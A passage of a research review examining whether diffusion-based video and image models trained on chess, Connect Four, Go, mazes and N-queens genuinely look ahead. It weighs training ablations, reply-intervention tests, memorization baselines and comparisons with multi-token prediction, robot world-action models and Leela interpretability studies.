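An old opening trap shows what such a line can look like. Black's bishop on g4 pins White's knight on f3, because the white queen stands behind it on d1. Suppose a model playing White moves the knight anyway and captures a pawn on e5. Black has three natural replies:

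| Black's reply | What follows | Result for White |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop takes queen | Bishop takes f7 with check, king to e7, knight to d5 | Checkmate |
| Pawn takes knight | Queen takes bishop | A pawn ahead |
| Knight takes knight | The black knight now protects the bishop | A knight lost for a pawn |

If the model's line continues with the bishop taking the queen, the knight move looks brilliant. Every move in that line is legal, every board can be correct, and White plays the best moves to the end, but Black's reply is a mistake. If Black instead takes the knight with its own knight, White is behind by about two pawns' worth of material, which the formula converts to a 32% win probability. The line shows a certain win, so it overstates White's chances by 68 percentage points.

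Razlighi and colleagues call this pattern "wishful thinking". A simple explanation is that the video model, like DiffuSearch, was never trained on lines that start with a mistake, so it had no examples of how mistakes are refuted. When it generates a bad move, it continues as if the move were good.

The name may still be too strong. By definition, any reply other than the best one makes the first move look better than it is. Often only one reply punishes a blunder, so even a random legal reply would make the blunder look much better. Razlighi and colleagues don't report a baseline of random replies. Without one, the 35.9 points show that the model misses refutations, but not that it favors replies that suit its move.

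Related problems occur outside chess when one model generates both an agent's actions and their consequences. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a policy model to predict the next action and a separate world model to predict the next state and reward. This makes it possible to test one plan against several outcomes, including bad ones.

People make similar mistakes. *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing* (Cowley and Byrne, 2004) found that masters produced lines that refuted their own plans more readily than novices did. According to BioEd Online's *science secret grand masters revealed*, novices convinced themselves to play bad moves by focusing on the replies that helped them.

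A generated continuation is therefore a poor check on its own first move. A program that accepted every move whose continuation ended well would accept the knight capture on e5. A better check would be to give the model the position after the capture and have it predict Black's best move separately. In the test on 1,411 puzzles, separate predictions were more accurate than the moves in generated continuations, but those positions all followed correct play, so it is still unknown whether the model would find the refutation of its own mistake.

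The continuation is no more reliable as an explanation. In the example, the model may have given up its queen because it expected Black to take it, as the line suggests, or it may have chosen the capture because it resembled successful captures and generated a continuation to match. Even when the video model's first move is correct, almost half of the replies it generates are not the best ones, so the continuation would often give a reader a false reason for a good move.

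## Whether the choice depends on the generated continuation

A generated continuation could improve the first move even if most of the replies in it are wrong. It might help during training, because a network trained to generate future moves and boards learns more about the game. Or it might help during play, because the model uses the continuation while choosing its move. The model is planning with the continuation only in the second case. Researchers have tested the training benefit many times, but they have apparently only once changed a game-playing diffusion model's continuation to see whether its first move changes too.

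### Training with and without future moves

Razlighi and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same data for the same number of steps. One model in each pair learned to draw only the first move and its result. The other learned to draw up to eight moves or, for the image model, the whole route. The table gives the accuracy of the first move alone.

| Task | Model | First move only | With continuation |
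|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 80,000 lines | Video | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| Chess, 400,000 lines | Video | 21.4% | 24.6% |
| Chess, one million lines | Video | 33.7% | 41.7% |
| Terrain route | Video | 82.5% | 95.0% |
| Terrain route | Image | 83.1% | 97.3% |
| Connect Four, hard positions | Video | 65.4% | 64.5% |

In chess, the benefit grows with the amount of data, from 2.3 points to 8.0. Connect Four is the exception, since the model trained on first moves alone did slightly better on the standard test positions, at 69.1% against 65.8%. An exact solver produced the Connect Four lines, so errors in them can't be the reason. The lines may be too short, since eight plies contain only four moves by each side and some of the hard positions take a dozen or more moves to win.

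The chess model gained 14.7 points on puzzles with a one-move solution, 8.3 on two-move puzzles and a little over 6 on longer ones. If it chose better because it predicted the rest of the line, the long puzzles should have gained the most. Nearly all the one-move puzzles are mates in one, where there is no reply to predict. The model probably gained most on these because many longer training lines end in checkmate, so learning to generate whole lines gives it more training on mating moves.

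A line also contains several decisions, so each training example teaches more than a single move does. To control for this, Razlighi and colleagues trained other models on the same decisions as separate examples. With 80,000 chess lines and equal computation, this control reached 6.3%. After 2.3 times as much training, enough to cover every decision once, it reached 12.0%, one percentage point more than the model that generated whole lines. In chess, generating the moves together therefore seems to reduce the training needed without teaching anything that separate examples can't. The average line of 3.6 plies contains about 2.3 moves by the side solving the puzzle, so the separate examples probably left out the opponent's replies. If so, the gain didn't require practice in predicting replies.

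On terrain maps, separate examples were a poorer substitute, raising the video model from 82.5% to 85.3%, about a fifth of the way to 95.0%. The one-move image model had trained on every position along each route from the start, and three times as much training brought it to 94.5%, still short of 97.3%.

### A wall down one of two corridors

Razlighi and colleagues built the maze task mentioned earlier, the *delayed-cue fork*, to find out what a model learns from a drawn route. Two mirror-image corridors lead away from the start. A single wall blocks one of them $k$ cells from the fork, so the correct first step is into the other. Every map has a twin with the wall on the opposite side, so a model that ignores the wall scores 50%.

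Four video models trained on the same 40,000 maps for 2,500 steps. All of them learned to draw the correct first step, but their targets differed in what followed:

- no further moves
- eight moves along the route
- three moves along the route
- seven moves that wander off the route

The model that drew no further moves got 99.4% of first steps right when the wall was one cell away, 92.8% at two cells and 57.8% at three. From five cells on, it did no better than chance. The model that drew eight route moves scored 99% or more up to eight cells and 91.6% at twelve. Drawing three route moves helped only up to three cells. Wandering moves also helped at three cells but not at five or beyond, even though they made the clip as long as the eight-move route did. Extra frames therefore aren't enough, and the drawn moves have to lead toward the place where the wall matters.

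When the wall is eight cells away, a model that draws only the first step has to learn a direct link between two distant parts of the picture. A model that draws the whole route also has to draw the eighth step, and the moving figure is then right beside the part of the picture that shows whether that cell is open. Each earlier frame only has to agree with the next one, so training can build the long link out of short ones.

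More training makes up for the missing route:

| Training target | Steps | Wall 3 to 8 cells away | Wall 12 cells away |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 2,500 | 54.2% | about 50% |
| First step | 5,000 | 84.7% | 70.9% |
| First step | 20,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Every route step, as separate examples | 2,500 | 53.4% | – |
| Every route step, as separate examples | 20,000 | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| Eight-move route | 2,500 | 99.7% | 91.6% |

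Only one in eight of the separate examples shows the fork, so at 2,500 training steps that model had little training on the decision. By 20,000 steps it had trained on each fork as often as the original first-step model had, and it did far better than that model at long distances. Training on the other route steps evidently helped, though less than drawing the route in one clip did.

The first-step model's perfect score after 20,000 steps shows that a network can learn this rule without ever drawing a route. Razlighi and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from training and not from using the route during play. But the fork doesn't rule out that a model trained to draw routes also uses them. Such a model still generates the whole clip at test time, and the chain of short connections could run through the later frames. Its accuracy drops once the wall is beyond the eight drawn moves, to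 96% at 10 cells, 87% at 14 and 71% at 16. This drop would be expected if training had taught the model to connect only over a limited distance, but also if the model were getting the answer from its own route.

### Dead ends in N-queens

In N-queens, the distance between a choice and its consequence can be counted in moves. Razlighi and colleagues compared two image models on the boards described earlier, where one of two candidate squares leads to a dead end. One model was trained to draw only the next queen, and the other to draw all the missing queens. They scored both models on the next queen.

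| Training target | Dead end at once | After one more queen | After two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next queen | 71.7% | 62.3% | 48.5% |
| All missing queens | 90.4% | 80.2% | 58.7% |

There are 1,200 boards at each depth. At the greatest depth, training on full solutions improves the model's performance from chance to modestly above chance. As in chess, the benefit is largest when the consequences are nearest. Part of the benefit may come from the extra labeled queens, which this experiment did not control for by presenting the later queens as separate examples.

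Language models get a similar benefit from *multi-token prediction*, even though they cannot consult the extra predictions when answering. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict several upcoming tokens at once, but used only the next-token output when the models wrote their answers. On star graphs with two arms, predicting one extra token in training raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. On logic puzzles that require true-or-false values satisfying a set of clauses, predicting seven tokens raised it from 10.4% to 87.5%, although accuracy on Countdown rose by less than five points. In a two-layer network, they found that the first layer locates the goal and the second finds the vertex before it. This resembles the backward decoding that Trainin and colleagues observed, but it happens within a single pass.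 Razlighi and colleagues draw the same parallel for the continuations in their work.

### Changing the opponent's reply

Razlighi and colleagues tested directly whether the trained chess video model's first move depends on the rest of its clip. They fixed the frames that show the opponent's reply, using either Stockfish's refutation of the model's first move or a weak reply, and let the model generate the rest. In either case, the first move changed on only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles. The video model trained on one million puzzles gets the first move wrong in more than half of its puzzles, so a model that checked its move against the reply should have had many errors to correct.

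However, the first move stayed visible during the test, and this weakens the result considerably. The frame for the reply shows the board after the first move. In the opening trap described earlier, White's knight captures a pawn on e5 and Black's knight takes it. If a fixed frame shows Black making that capture, White must have moved the knight to e5. For a first move $a$, a position $s$ and a fixed reply frame $z$, an ideal network follows Bayes' rule:

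$$p(a\mid s,z)\;\propto\;p(a\mid s)\,p(z\mid a,s).$$

The probability $p(z\mid a,s)$ is zero for every first move except the knight capture, so the capture gets all the probability, however bad it is. The network has to complete a consistent clip, which means keeping the move that led to the reply. Even a model that normally relied on its continuation to choose a move would therefore probably keep its first move here.

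The way the experimenters fixed the frames could also be a problem. If they added as much noise to these frames as to the rest of the clip, the frames carried no information in the first denoising step, and the video model's final move is already set by that step in 60% of runs. If they left the frames clean, the network received clean frames where it had only received noisy ones in training, and it may not have used them. A useful check would have been whether the model's own follow-up move changed with the reply. If it did, the network was using the fixed frames, and the stability of the first move would be stronger evidence that the choice doesn't depend on the continuation. Razlighi and colleagues report no such check.

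A masked model such as DiffuSearch would allow a fairer test, because an experimenter could fill in the reply's move token and leave the first move and all the boards blank. The reply would have to be legal after several first moves, so that it doesn't reveal which one was played. In Stockfish's lines, the reply never refutes the best move before it. If a network had learned this and used its continuation to choose the first move, it should become less likely to play any move that the given reply refutes. Replies that don't refute that move, but are equally common in the training data, would serve as a control.

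It would be better to interfere with the continuation in several ways than in only one. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) applies six conditions to a chess model that has four hidden "thought" positions before its move. One fills those positions with the model's padding token and another with zeros, which helps separate the effect of their content from the effects of sequence length and unfamiliar input. The paper warns that an effect found with a single kind of corruption might be a side effect of that corruption. A null result from a single intervention might likewise be specific to that intervention.

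The one-step readout is better evidence that the video model doesn't need its finished continuation to choose a move. After one denoising step, the later frames are still a blend of possible games, yet the first move is more accurate than after a full run. The network may still use the positions of the later frames during that first pass, before they show anything definite.

### Preparing a future without drawing it

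Some robot controllers combine a video generator with a smaller network that produces the robot's movements. The two learn together to predict the coming frames and the right actions. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a controller needs to generate the frames when it acts. On a set of simulated two-armed tasks, two designs that generated future frames succeeded 90.6% and 91.3% of the time. A controller that trained on future video but didn't generate it when acting succeeded 91.8% of the time. Without any video training, success fell to 83.8%. As with the chess and maze models, predicting the future seemed to help mainly in training.

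Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, found that this holds only under familiar conditions. They compared controllers built on the same video generator, a version of the Wan2.2 model that Razlighi and colleagues fine-tuned for chess:

| Test | Generates future frames | No future frames when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
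| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, seen only on video without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

They then took the controller that generates frames and, without retraining it, stopped its video generation early. A single pass over future frames made of pure noise gave almost all of the benefit, and the remaining nine passes added at most 1.8 points in any test. But when they trained a version with zeros in place of the noisy frames, average success dropped from 94.2% to 54.9%. They attribute the drop to the generator's earlier training, which had taught it to turn noise into video but never to work from zeros.

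A controller can therefore depend heavily on future positions without depending on a finished picture of the future. Razlighi and colleagues' altered-reply test would miss this dependence because it changed what some later frames showed but left the network's processing of the others in place. It also used ordinary puzzles from the same source as the training data, and the robot controllers relied least on future frames in familiar conditions. The robot tests had no opponent, though, so they can't show whether a chess model prepares for good replies.

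### DiffuSearch with random replies

For DiffuSearch, the closest evidence comes from varying the quality of the training lines. Ye and colleagues always kept Stockfish's first move and changed what came after it:

| Future in the training line | First move matches Stockfish |
|---|---|
| None | 22.10% |
| Random moves and random boards | 22.69% |
| Random moves, correct boards | 39.47% |
| Stockfish's moves, correct boards | 41.31% |

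The full method gains 19.2 points over training without a future. Making the boards correct accounts for 16.8 of them, and making the later moves good accounts for 1.8. The test has more than 62,000 positions, so 1.8 points is more than sampling error, though another training run might change that figure somewhat.

Most of the gain can't come from foreseeing good replies, because the model in the third row could at best learn to expect each of the opponent's legal moves equally often. In the e5 trap, its line would show Black recapturing the knight no more often than making some pointless pawn move, so a player couldn't learn from it that a move loses a piece.

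Random boards don't help because they have no connection to the moves. Correct boards show what each move does, even when the move is pointless. They also make many training examples easy, because when part of the next board is visible, the network can infer the first move from the squares that changed. The drawn route in the fork similarly helps the network learn a distant decision from nearby evidence. The single DiffuSearch model still matched Stockfish 34.7% of the time with no future tokens, which suggests the same benefit from training.

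The network could still be searching implicitly one ply ahead. It might generate the board after its first move, detect a hanging piece and change the move, and this would count as look-ahead even if everything after that board were random. The ablation doesn't rule this out, because the first future board is the same in the last two rows. It does rule out longer look-ahead as the source of most of the gain.

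The average may also understate how much replies matter in some positions. The test positions come from ordinary games, and in many of them no single reply is decisive. If a good reply were crucial in one position out of ten, an overall gain of 1.8 points could come from a gain of 18 points in those positions. Puzzle scores for the model trained on random replies would show whether this happens, but Ye and colleagues report only its accuracy on ordinary positions.

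The defender can also object that 10,000 games are too few. At that size, DiffuSearch rarely predicts Stockfish's reply even when it trains on Stockfish's lines, so good replies had little chance to help. With 100,000 games its continuations are much more accurate, and it makes better use of additional layers:

| Layers, 100,000 games | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuSearch | 11.3% | 31.3% | 42.6% | 48.7% | 51.9% |
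| Next-move network | 29.6% | 35.4% | 36.9% | 36.6% | 35.0% |

Ye and colleagues think that more layers let the first move and the future influence each other more times, as more simulations do in a tree search. But a network that has to learn whole boards also has more use for extra layers than one that learns a single move per position, whether or not it uses those boards to choose its moves. Repeating the random-reply experiment with 100,000 games would be a better test. If the gap between random and good replies grew well beyond two points, foresight would be the natural explanation.

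### Boards as working memory

Nous's next-move accuracy falls from 30.2% to 21.2% without intermediate boards, and Daggupati infers from this that the boards serve as working memory. But the boards take up 355 of the 441 tokens in a line, while the five moves take up only 15, so removing the boards also removes most of the training signal and most of the space in which the network could compute anything about the future. This single comparison can't separate the effects of these losses.

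The drop is smaller than DiffuSearch's 26 points, but it occurred in a much larger model with far more data. That counts against the idea that the boards help only by making up for a lack of training games. It is still weak evidence that Nous uses its generated line to choose a move. The program that selects the move doesn't read the generated boards, so they can affect the choice only inside the network, either through what the network learned from boards in training or through its attention to them during a forward pass.

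## Whether the ability holds across positions and games

Most of the chess experiments so far used puzzles, which always contain a winning move. A player who knows that a position is a puzzle can start by looking at checks and sacrifices, whereas in an ordinary game most sacrifices just lose a piece. A model could therefore do well on puzzles and still be unreliable in ordinary games.

### What puzzles leave out

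Lichess accepts a puzzle solution only if every other move would leave the player considerably worse off, apart from alternative checkmates. This rule makes scoring easy but selects positions where the best move stands out. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move, without search or denoising. The network chose Stockfish's top move in 70.5% of puzzles but in only 56.3% of ordinary test positions. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a quiet position often has several moves of nearly equal value and a model that picks the second-best one is marked wrong.

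The training data also excluded all boards with material that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens. On boards with such material, accuracy fell by less than three points on puzzles, to 67.7%, but fell to about 30% on ordinary positions. The second drop probably looks worse than it is, because boards with extra queens are often already won many times over, which makes it harder to match the engine's exact choice. Still, testing only on puzzles would have missed this drop almost completely.

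A fair test of generality would take positions from games whether or not they contain a tactic, and score each move by how much it worsens the position. It would also include tempting sacrifices that fail, positions unlike the training data, and complete games, where one mistake can undo many good moves. Ye and colleagues tested DiffuSearch on puzzles, ordinary positions, and tournament games. Razlighi and colleagues report chess results only for puzzles and boards derived from them, but they examined recall and depth much more closely.

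### Recall of training positions

Razlighi and colleagues built a copying program to measure how well memory alone would do. For each test puzzle, it looks through the training positions with the same side to move, finds the one that differs in the fewest squares, and plays the correct move from that position. A second version plays the most common move among the 16 nearest positions.

| Test puzzles | Nearest position | Majority of 16 | Image model |
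|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4 squares differ from training | 52.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| All | 18.6% | 27.0% | 56.0% |
| 13 to 16 squares differ | 8.7% | 16.8% | 50.4% |

Copying scores almost as well as the model when a near-duplicate exists, but it loses 44 points on positions far from the training data, while the model loses fewer than 12. Exact repeats can't explain the model's score either, since only 17 of the 10,000 test positions occur in the training lines. The model could still be reusing fragments of positions, though, because counting squares is a crude measure of similarity. Two boards can differ on 16 squares and still contain the same attack on the king.

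Razlighi and colleagues also transformed 2,000 puzzles into equivalent ones. Swapping the colors and flipping the board top to bottom changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.2 points. This is weak evidence against recall because the copying program also passes this test. Presumably, three million puzzles contain positions similar to the swapped board about as often as positions similar to the original. Mirroring the board left to right is a harder test because kings usually castle toward the same side, which makes mirrored positions look unusual. Mirroring lowered the image model's accuracy by 1.9 points and the video model's by 2.7, only a few percent of each model's accuracy. The copying program lost 4.3 points, nearly a quarter of its accuracy.

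The most demanding of these tests changes a single piece, such as moving one rook a file over in the double queen sacrifice described earlier, and checks what the network plays. Razlighi and colleagues did this with thousands of boards, removing one piece or moving it to a neighboring square without touching the squares of the original answer. They then used Stockfish to separate the new boards where the original move was still clearly best from those where another move was.

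| Player | Keeps its move where the old answer is still best | Keeps its move where another is best | Finds the new best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest position | 36.2% | 32.1% | 6.7% |
| Majority of 16 nearest | 56.5% | 48.1% | 12.5% |
| Image model | 82.3% | 35.3% | 39.5% |
| Image model, one step | 94.7% | 35.9% | 43.6% |
| Video model, one step | 95.8% | 37.0% | 45.5% |

The change barely affects the copying program's choice, while the image model is 47 points less likely to keep its move when another becomes best. The image model's choice therefore depends on details that overall similarity between boards doesn't capture. A learned pattern can include such details too, so the result doesn't establish look-ahead. On boards where another move is best, the model still keeps the old one more than a third of the time, and at least a quarter of the time it plays neither the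 old move nor the new best one.

The one-step video model kept its outdated move less often when trained on more data, 48.1% of the time after one million puzzles and 37.0% after three million. Two language models that Razlighi and colleagues fine-tuned on the same one million puzzles did worse. The one that received a picture of the board and answered in text kept its outdated move 61.1% of the time, and the one that received the position as text did so 65.6% of the time. Both also solved fewer puzzles overall, about 41% to 42% compared with 50.5% for the video model, so some of the difference may reflect weaker play.

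### How deep the puzzles are

A model that looks ahead only a few plies should fail on puzzles where the right move depends on what happens after that. Razlighi and colleagues labeled each test puzzle with the shallowest search depth at which Stockfish chooses the right move. For comparison, they used a *one-ply rule*, which plays a checkmate if there is one, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check.

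| Stockfish depth needed | Number of puzzles | Video model, one step | Image model, one step | One-ply rule | Majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,748 | 69.2% | 67.8% | 42.3% | 29.2% |
| 2–3 | 1,246 | 47.5% | 48.0% | 23.4% | 19.4% |
| 4–5 | 537 | 44.1% | 41.5% | 23.6% | 20.3% |
| 6–9 | 317 | 41.0% | 37.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 10–30 | 145 | 44.8% | 39.3% | 24.1% | 15.9% |

Stockfish needs only depth 1 to solve more than three-quarters of the puzzles. But even at depth 1, it follows captures until the position is quiet and evaluates the result with a network trained on deeper searches. The one-ply rule solves fewer than half of the puzzles that Stockfish solves at depth 1.

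After the first drop, the video model's accuracy stays between 41% and 48%. On puzzles where Stockfish needs depth 10 or more, the model is right almost twice as often as the rule, so it must be responding to something that simple rules and copying don't capture. A model that relied only on looking, say, four plies ahead would do much worse on those puzzles.

But we would also expect a flat curve from a model that doesn't calculate these lines at all. The one-ply rule considers only the immediate move, and its curve is just as flat. If a network has learned which features usually accompany a winning sacrifice, the number of plies an engine needs to verify the sacrifice may hardly matter. A network that looks two plies ahead and then judges the position by its features could also produce the same curve. The curve's height shows that the model has learned more than shallow rules, but we can't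 tell from its shape whether the model looks many plies ahead or recognizes patterns well.

The curve may not be quite flat, either. With only 145 puzzles in the deepest group, the margin of error is about eight points either way. Puzzles that need depth 6 or more are also harder for people, with an average rating of 2232 against 1649 for the rest. Compared with other puzzles of similar rating, the video model's solve rate on them is 2.4 points lower and the image model's is 8.3 points lower. This comparison may understate the effect of depth, because depth is part of what raises a puzzle's rating.

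### Sacrifices and checkmates

Sacrifices are a useful check because the one-ply rule tends to take material instead of giving it up. The rule finds 26.8% of the first moves in the 1,001 test puzzles that Lichess tags as sacrifices, while the one-step video model finds 55.6%. The tag covers the whole solution, so the first move may not be a sacrifice. Razlighi and colleagues therefore used *static exchange evaluation*, which adds up the captures and recaptures on one square, to find the 699 puzzles where the first move gives up material. The video model finds 52.6% of those moves and the image model 48.2%, while the one-ply rule and copying each find at most 26.6%.

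Accuracy does fall as forced checkmates get longer. The one-step video model finds the first move in 92.4% of mates in one, 87.2% of mates in two, 76.7% of mates in three and 64.4% of longer mates. Mate length measures the distance to the goal exactly, unlike Stockfish's depth setting. Limited look-ahead would produce this decline, although longer mates also tend to have less familiar patterns. Even on the longest mates, the model does better than the 57.5% it scores on puzzles that don't end in mate, perhaps because an exposed king is itself a good clue.

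### Solving the whole puzzle

A model can choose the right first move without having worked out the moves that follow. If it has worked them out, it should usually find the later moves too, since each new position leaves less to calculate. Razlighi and colleagues tested this by giving the models the true board after each reply and counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. With one denoising step, the image model solved 38.3% of puzzles and the video model solved 40.5%.

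| Moves by the solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 90.2% | 47.0% | 23.6% | 11.4% |
| Video model | 92.2% | 49.4% | 25.8% | 12.3% |

The video model finds the first move in about 57% of puzzles, both in those with three solver moves and in longer ones. Of the puzzles it starts correctly, it completes only about 45% of the three-move ones and about a fifth of the longer ones. Its accuracy on later moves is 66% across all puzzles. If it made each later decision independently at that rate, it would complete 44% of the three-move puzzles it starts correctly, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

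This is some of the best evidence against the idea that the model calculates the whole line before its first move. If it had followed a sacrifice through to mate, it should not miss the mate so often when the mate is closer. The model may still look ahead over part of the line, enough to favor the sacrifice without working out the details.

The image model solves 38.3% of all puzzles, somewhat more than the 33.1% expected if its success on each move were independent, probably because an easy puzzle tends to be easy throughout. Its solve rate falls from 89.8% for puzzles rated below 1000 to 3.8% for those rated above 2500. Accepting equally good alternative moves raises the overall rate only to 38.8%, so strict scoring explains almost none of the failures.

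### Nous in complete games

Nous is an example of how a model can perform outside puzzles. Daggupati measured its *centipawn loss*, the amount by which its moves worsen the engine's evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn. The last column converts the average loss into win probability, using the Lichess formula and starting from an equal position.

| Phase | Average loss | Equivalent drop in win probability |
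|---|---|---|
| Opening | 47 | 4 points |
| Middlegame | 193 | 17 points |
| Endgame | 149 | 13 points |

An average loss of nearly two pawns per move in the middlegame is very large, though a few big blunders could account for much of it. Pebblebed describes the same pattern in public games, where Nous often outplays higher-rated bots in the opening, then starts tactics in the middlegame that it can't always finish.

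Daggupati takes the weak middlegame as a sign that Nous can't calculate deeply enough. That is plausible, but other differences between the phases could also explain it. Opening positions recur from game to game, so a network can learn good moves for them without calculating. Nous stopped castling properly when one set of training data left out opening positions, and it recovered the skill when they returned. Openings also offer fewer chances to lose a rook in one move, while a large centipawn loss in a won endgame may not change the result. Comparing Nous with another engine or with human players of similar strength would show how unusual its pattern is.

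The technical report warns that puzzle tests overstate tactical strength in play, because a puzzle always contains a tactic. For example, reinforcement learning improved Nous's first moves on tactics but did not change its results against the two weakest Stockfish settings, which stayed at 97% and 88%. There was little room to improve on 97%, but some on 88%. In 93% of the puzzles that the training corrected, the solution was already among the model's top five candidates. The training mostly moved those candidates up the list, which helps when one of them is known to win but can hurt when none does.

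### Go and Connect Four

Razlighi and colleagues used the same method for other games but trained a separate model for each, so their results show that the method works beyond chess but not that a model's chess skill transfers to Go. The closest evidence of a shared skill comes from a single model trained on both Connect Four and terrain maps. It kept the win in 77.3% of hard Connect Four positions, about the same as a model trained only on that game, and found the optimal route on 83.4% of maps, compared with 87.3% for a model trained only on maps.

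Unlike the chess tests, the Go test uses positions from the middle of ordinary games between strong amateurs. These positions don't necessarily contain a winning tactic, although the researchers left out games that were already decided. With one denoising step, the image model matches KataGo's choice 31.1% of the time. Copying the nearest training position matches it only 1.7% of the time, so recalling whole boards helps very little here. Still, the test provides little evidence about look-ahead. KataGo's own policy network, without search, matches the move KataGo chooses with search 74.0% of the time, so a network can find most of these moves in a single pass.

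In Connect Four, an exact solver can compute how many moves away a forced win is. In hard positions, the one-step image model keeps the win 81.5% of the time when the win is one to three of the model's own moves away, 84.9% at four to seven, 79.5% at eight to eleven and 72.5% at twelve or more. A heuristic that looks one move ahead scores 14 to 21 percentage points lower in every group.

As with the chess puzzles, the curve falls much less than one would expect if the model had to calculate all the way to the win. But the model only has to choose a column that keeps the position won, and often several do. In one of the hard positions, six of the seven columns do. A player with a good sense of which squares matter can avoid the losing column without knowing how the game ends.

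A model can do well on single positions and still fail to win most complete games that it should win. The video model won only 28.7% of 150 games against the exact solver from winning positions, even though it chose each move afresh on the real board. A player that kept the win in 90% of its decisions would win about 28% of games that required twelve such decisions in a row.

### Changing a map in mid-route

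Razlighi and colleagues changed the terrain maps after the model had completed a third of its route. They either put a wall on the next cell or opened up a better route by turning some mud or sand into ordinary floor. The table gives the share of runs in which the rest of the route was optimal on the new map, with results for the same maps left unchanged in brackets.

| Change | Image model, one move per call | Video model, one move per call | Video model, whole clip |
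|---|---|---|---|
| Wall on the next cell | 91.9% (91.2%) | 83.6% (89.6%) | 0.0% (91.0%) |
| Cheaper route opens | 80.6% (77.6%) | 72.9% (71.4%) | 10.6% (74.2%) |

Models that choose again after every move adapt to a new wall with little or no loss, but a model that carries out a whole clip of moves hits the wall every time because it generated those moves before the wall existed.

The shortcut is the more informative change, because it can be some distance away and nothing forces the model off its old route. If the model takes the shortcut, its decision depends on terrain further along. But the models that choose again have no memory of the old route, because each call starts from a new picture, and the altered map is of the kind they trained on. The test shows that their choices follow the current state, but not that they can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

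Other maps test unfamiliar conditions more directly. The image model finds an optimal route on 88.8% of ordinary test maps without terrain costs, and the video model on 94.6%. On mazes, which neither model trained on, the rates are 78.4% and 84.4%. On routes of 21 to 32 steps, longer than those in the ordinary test, the rates fall to 47.0% and 66.6%. That decline could come from occasional errors adding up over more steps, rather than from the models losing track of distant goals. A model that got 97% of its steps right would complete only about 45% of 26-step routes.

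### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

Two studies of Leela also give reason to be cautious about generalizing from any one set of positions. Neither tested a diffusion model, so their results can only suggest what to look for in one.

Cruz calls Leela's look-ahead "highly context-dependent". The attention head in layer 12 matters a lot after a sacrifice but less in other lines. When all three moves end on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When the opponent replies on a different square, no single head has much effect, so a study of only those lines could miss look-ahead that is spread over many heads. An experimenter who studied only sacrifices would find a clear mechanism and might wrongly assume that it operates in every position. Patching experiments on a diffusion model would therefore need several kinds of puzzle.

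Leela can also favor the winning move in an intermediate layer and then play something else. Sandmann and colleagues call such positions *forgotten puzzles*. They found them with a *logit lens*, which takes the activations after a chosen layer, switches off what the later layers would add, and passes the result to the part of the network that outputs moves. Doing this at every layer shows how Leela's preference develops.

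They selected hard puzzles by the criteria of Jenner and colleagues and found 23,601 that Leela solves and 8,648 that it forgets. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if Leela also gave each later move of the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This made it unlikely that an intermediate layer had found the first move by luck.

They then repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of the follow-up move still lowered the probability of the right first move, and a probe could still identify the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The mechanism therefore seems to work in these positions. Yet in 68.3% of them, the final output replaces the solution, usually a check or a capture, with a quiet move. Leela's value network, a different part of the model, scores the position after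 the correct move higher than the one after the move played in 97.0% of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safety. To test the idea, they calculated a change in the activations that would make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it at layer 13. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its score rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

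The intervention shows that a preference for safety contributes. It restored solutions that Leela had already found, but it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the gain must come from making Leela more aggressive, and aggression helps in puzzles, which the paper describes as "adversarial by construction".

The training objective does not cause Leela to fail on the forgotten puzzles. Leela learns to imitate the results of its own search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Leela would have learned to play the solution if these positions had occurred in training. A preference that works well in ordinary games probably carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. The researchers saw forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the causal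 tests on only one network.

A diffusion model might therefore miss a sacrifice even though it represented the consequences. The models of Razlighi and colleagues are more likely to make the opposite error, playing a sacrifice without having represented what follows. Leela learned from complete games, in which caution usually helps. The image and video models learned only from positions with a winning move, so they may tend to choose forcing moves and sacrifices, which would make them look more far-sighted on puzzles than they are. Researchers could test this by giving them ordinary positions where a sacrifice looks promising but a quiet move is best, and counting how often they sacrifice anyway.
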